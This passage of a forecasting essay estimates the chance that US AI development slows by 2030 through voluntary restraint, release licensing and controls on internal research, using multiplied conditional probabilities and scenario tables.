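No one seems to have published a forecast of controls on internal research or of the full three-stage path. The closest is a Manifold question about a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027. It resolves yes if two of three things happen: an agreement among leading AI countries, voluntary slowdowns by at least three of the top five developers, or substantial barriers in at least three of the top five countries. American rules could therefore slow the whole frontier without meeting the conditions.

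Timelines for AI progress don't show how likely a slowdown is. The AI Futures Project publishes detailed timelines, but it assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible. Its estimates are therefore a useful baseline for what would happen without restraint, but they can't be used to predict a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's median experts expect human-level AI around 2050 if it arrives this century, but that date doesn't show how much restraint they expect before then.

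The government could also control research by leading an AI project itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated a 34% chance, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%, that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. In such a project, the government would decide when to start and stop training without needing a licensing system, but it might well use that power to go faster.

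### Multiplying the stages

The chance of the full sequence comes from multiplying three probabilities. Each after the first has to be conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier stages have happened:

*chance of full sequence = chance of continued restraint × chance of licensing given restraint × chance of internal controls given both*

Suppose the deadline is the end of 2030. With illustrative chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the result is:

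*0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128, or about 13%*

The 0.8 is the probability of restraint like that of 2026, with occasional pauses of a few weeks. It would be far too high as the probability that companies give up months every year. The 0.4 for licensing may be a little high for the United States, since experts gave only a 50% chance that any of three governments would impose any restriction on releases. There is no published forecast to compare with the estimate for internal controls.

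A sequence of three fairly likely events can still be unlikely. If the stages have probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%, the full path has a 32% chance. At 80%, 20% and 20%, it has about a 3% chance. Readers can easily miss this when a persuasive story explains how each stage leads to the next.

Unconditional chances would give the wrong answer, because a single event could make both kinds of rule much more likely. Imagine a 30% chance of an incident serious enough to change American politics. After it, licensing has a 0.8 chance and internal controls, given licensing, have a 0.5 chance. Without it, the chances are about 0.23 and 0.25. These numbers average out to the original 0.4 and 0.4, but they describe two very different futures:

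| | With a serious incident | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this future | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of the full sequence in it | 32% | About 5% |
| Contribution to the total | 9.6 points | 3.2 points |

Three-quarters of the 13% comes from futures with a serious incident. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance that the event would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15%. Using that instead of 30% as the chance of a serious incident lowers the chance of the full sequence to about 9%.

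A smaller incident could be enough, though. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but led to much stricter regulation. Public reactions can also go further than the evidence supports. AI Impacts notes that the Chernobyl disaster was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as proof that nuclear power should end.

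### When one stage replaces another

The 13% is the chance of this one path, and a slowdown could happen without it. A strict cap on research computing could slow the frontier even if the government never licensed releases. Congress could also regulate research before licensing releases. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would create an emergency power over internal use without requiring a general license.

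The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group later suggested that it may be good to start domestically. It also advises against combining computing minimums with limits on the models used for research, so in its plan either control can fully replace the other.

An earlier stage can also make a later one less likely. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected government restrictions to come late because voluntary restraint would take their place. The history of recombinant DNA regulation gives this some support. Once scientists had rules and NIH enforced them in the research it funded, Congress had less reason to pass a law. If AI companies pause after every incident and explain what they fixed, politicians may decide that licensing isn't urgent. If licensing does pass, it could satisfy voters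 who wanted something done and leave little pressure for controls on internal research, which they can't see.

Restraint could instead make licensing laws more likely. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives legislators an example to copy, and a company that already waits loses less when its rivals have to wait too. Other panelists read Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. The 0.4 chance of licensing given restraint should account for both, and may be no higher than the chance of licensing if companies stopped holding back.

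### Three weak stages

The full sequence could also happen without measurably slowing development. Suppose a developer pauses training for two weeks a year. It needs a license, but the 30-day review runs alongside its own tests and adds no delay. The law also makes it wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research. If it makes two models a year and each doubles the speed of research, each wait delays its research by seven days.

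The developer would lose about four weeks a year in total, but a measurable slowdown requires a loss of about ten. Newspapers could still truthfully report that companies were pausing, the government was licensing models and the law covered internal research.

To estimate the chance of a slowdown, then, it helps to list the different combinations of stages and give each its own chance of slowing the frontier by a fifth for a year. The numbers below are again illustrative. They keep the earlier probabilities and add a 0.1 chance that internal controls arrive without licensing:

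| What happens by the end of 2030 | Chance | Chance of a measurable slowdown if it does | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint, licensing and internal controls | 12.8% | 60% | 7.7 points |
| Restraint and licensing | 19.2% | 15% | 2.9 points |
| Restraint and internal controls | 4.8% | 50% | 2.4 points |
| Restraint alone | 43.2% | 5% | 2.2 points |
| Restraint doesn't continue | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
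| **Total** | **100%** | | **About 17%** |

Combinations that include controls on internal research get the highest chances because those controls apply to the work that advances the frontier. These chances are still well below 100% because a rule may be weak, or progress elsewhere may offset it. Restraint alone gets 5% because the pauses of 2026 were short. The last row is above zero because governments might impose rules after companies stopped restraining themselves.

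On these estimates, a measurable slowdown has a 17% chance and the full sequence of three stages 13%. Less than half of the 17% comes from futures where the full sequence happens, because in many of those futures the stages are too weak to slow development measurably.

### The input that matters most

Raising each chance by ten percentage points shows how much it matters:

| Change | Full sequence | Measurable slowdown |
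|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| Continued restraint: 0.8 to 0.9 | 14.4% | 18.0% |
| Licensing given restraint: 0.4 to 0.5 | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| Internal controls: 0.4 to 0.5 with licensing, and 0.1 to 0.2 without | 16.0% | 20.7% |

Continued restraint matters least, partly because it is already likely. Licensing and internal controls have the same effect on the probability of the full sequence because the calculation multiplies them. Internal controls matter most to the chance of a measurable slowdown. If companies continued to hold back but governments never controlled internal research, that chance would be about 9%, with the last row of the earlier table unchanged. If governments were certain to control it, the chance would be about 45%.

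Anyone who doubts these probabilities should therefore start with the estimates for internal controls. Evidence that Congress was about to pass a research rule would change the forecast more than another voluntary pause, even a fairly long one. Evidence about the rule's strength would matter almost as much as its passage. If internal controls were mostly short waiting periods, with half the assumed chance of slowing frontier development, the total probability would fall from 17% to 12%. If they were mostly strict limits on computing power, with one and a half times the assumed chance, it would rise to 22%.
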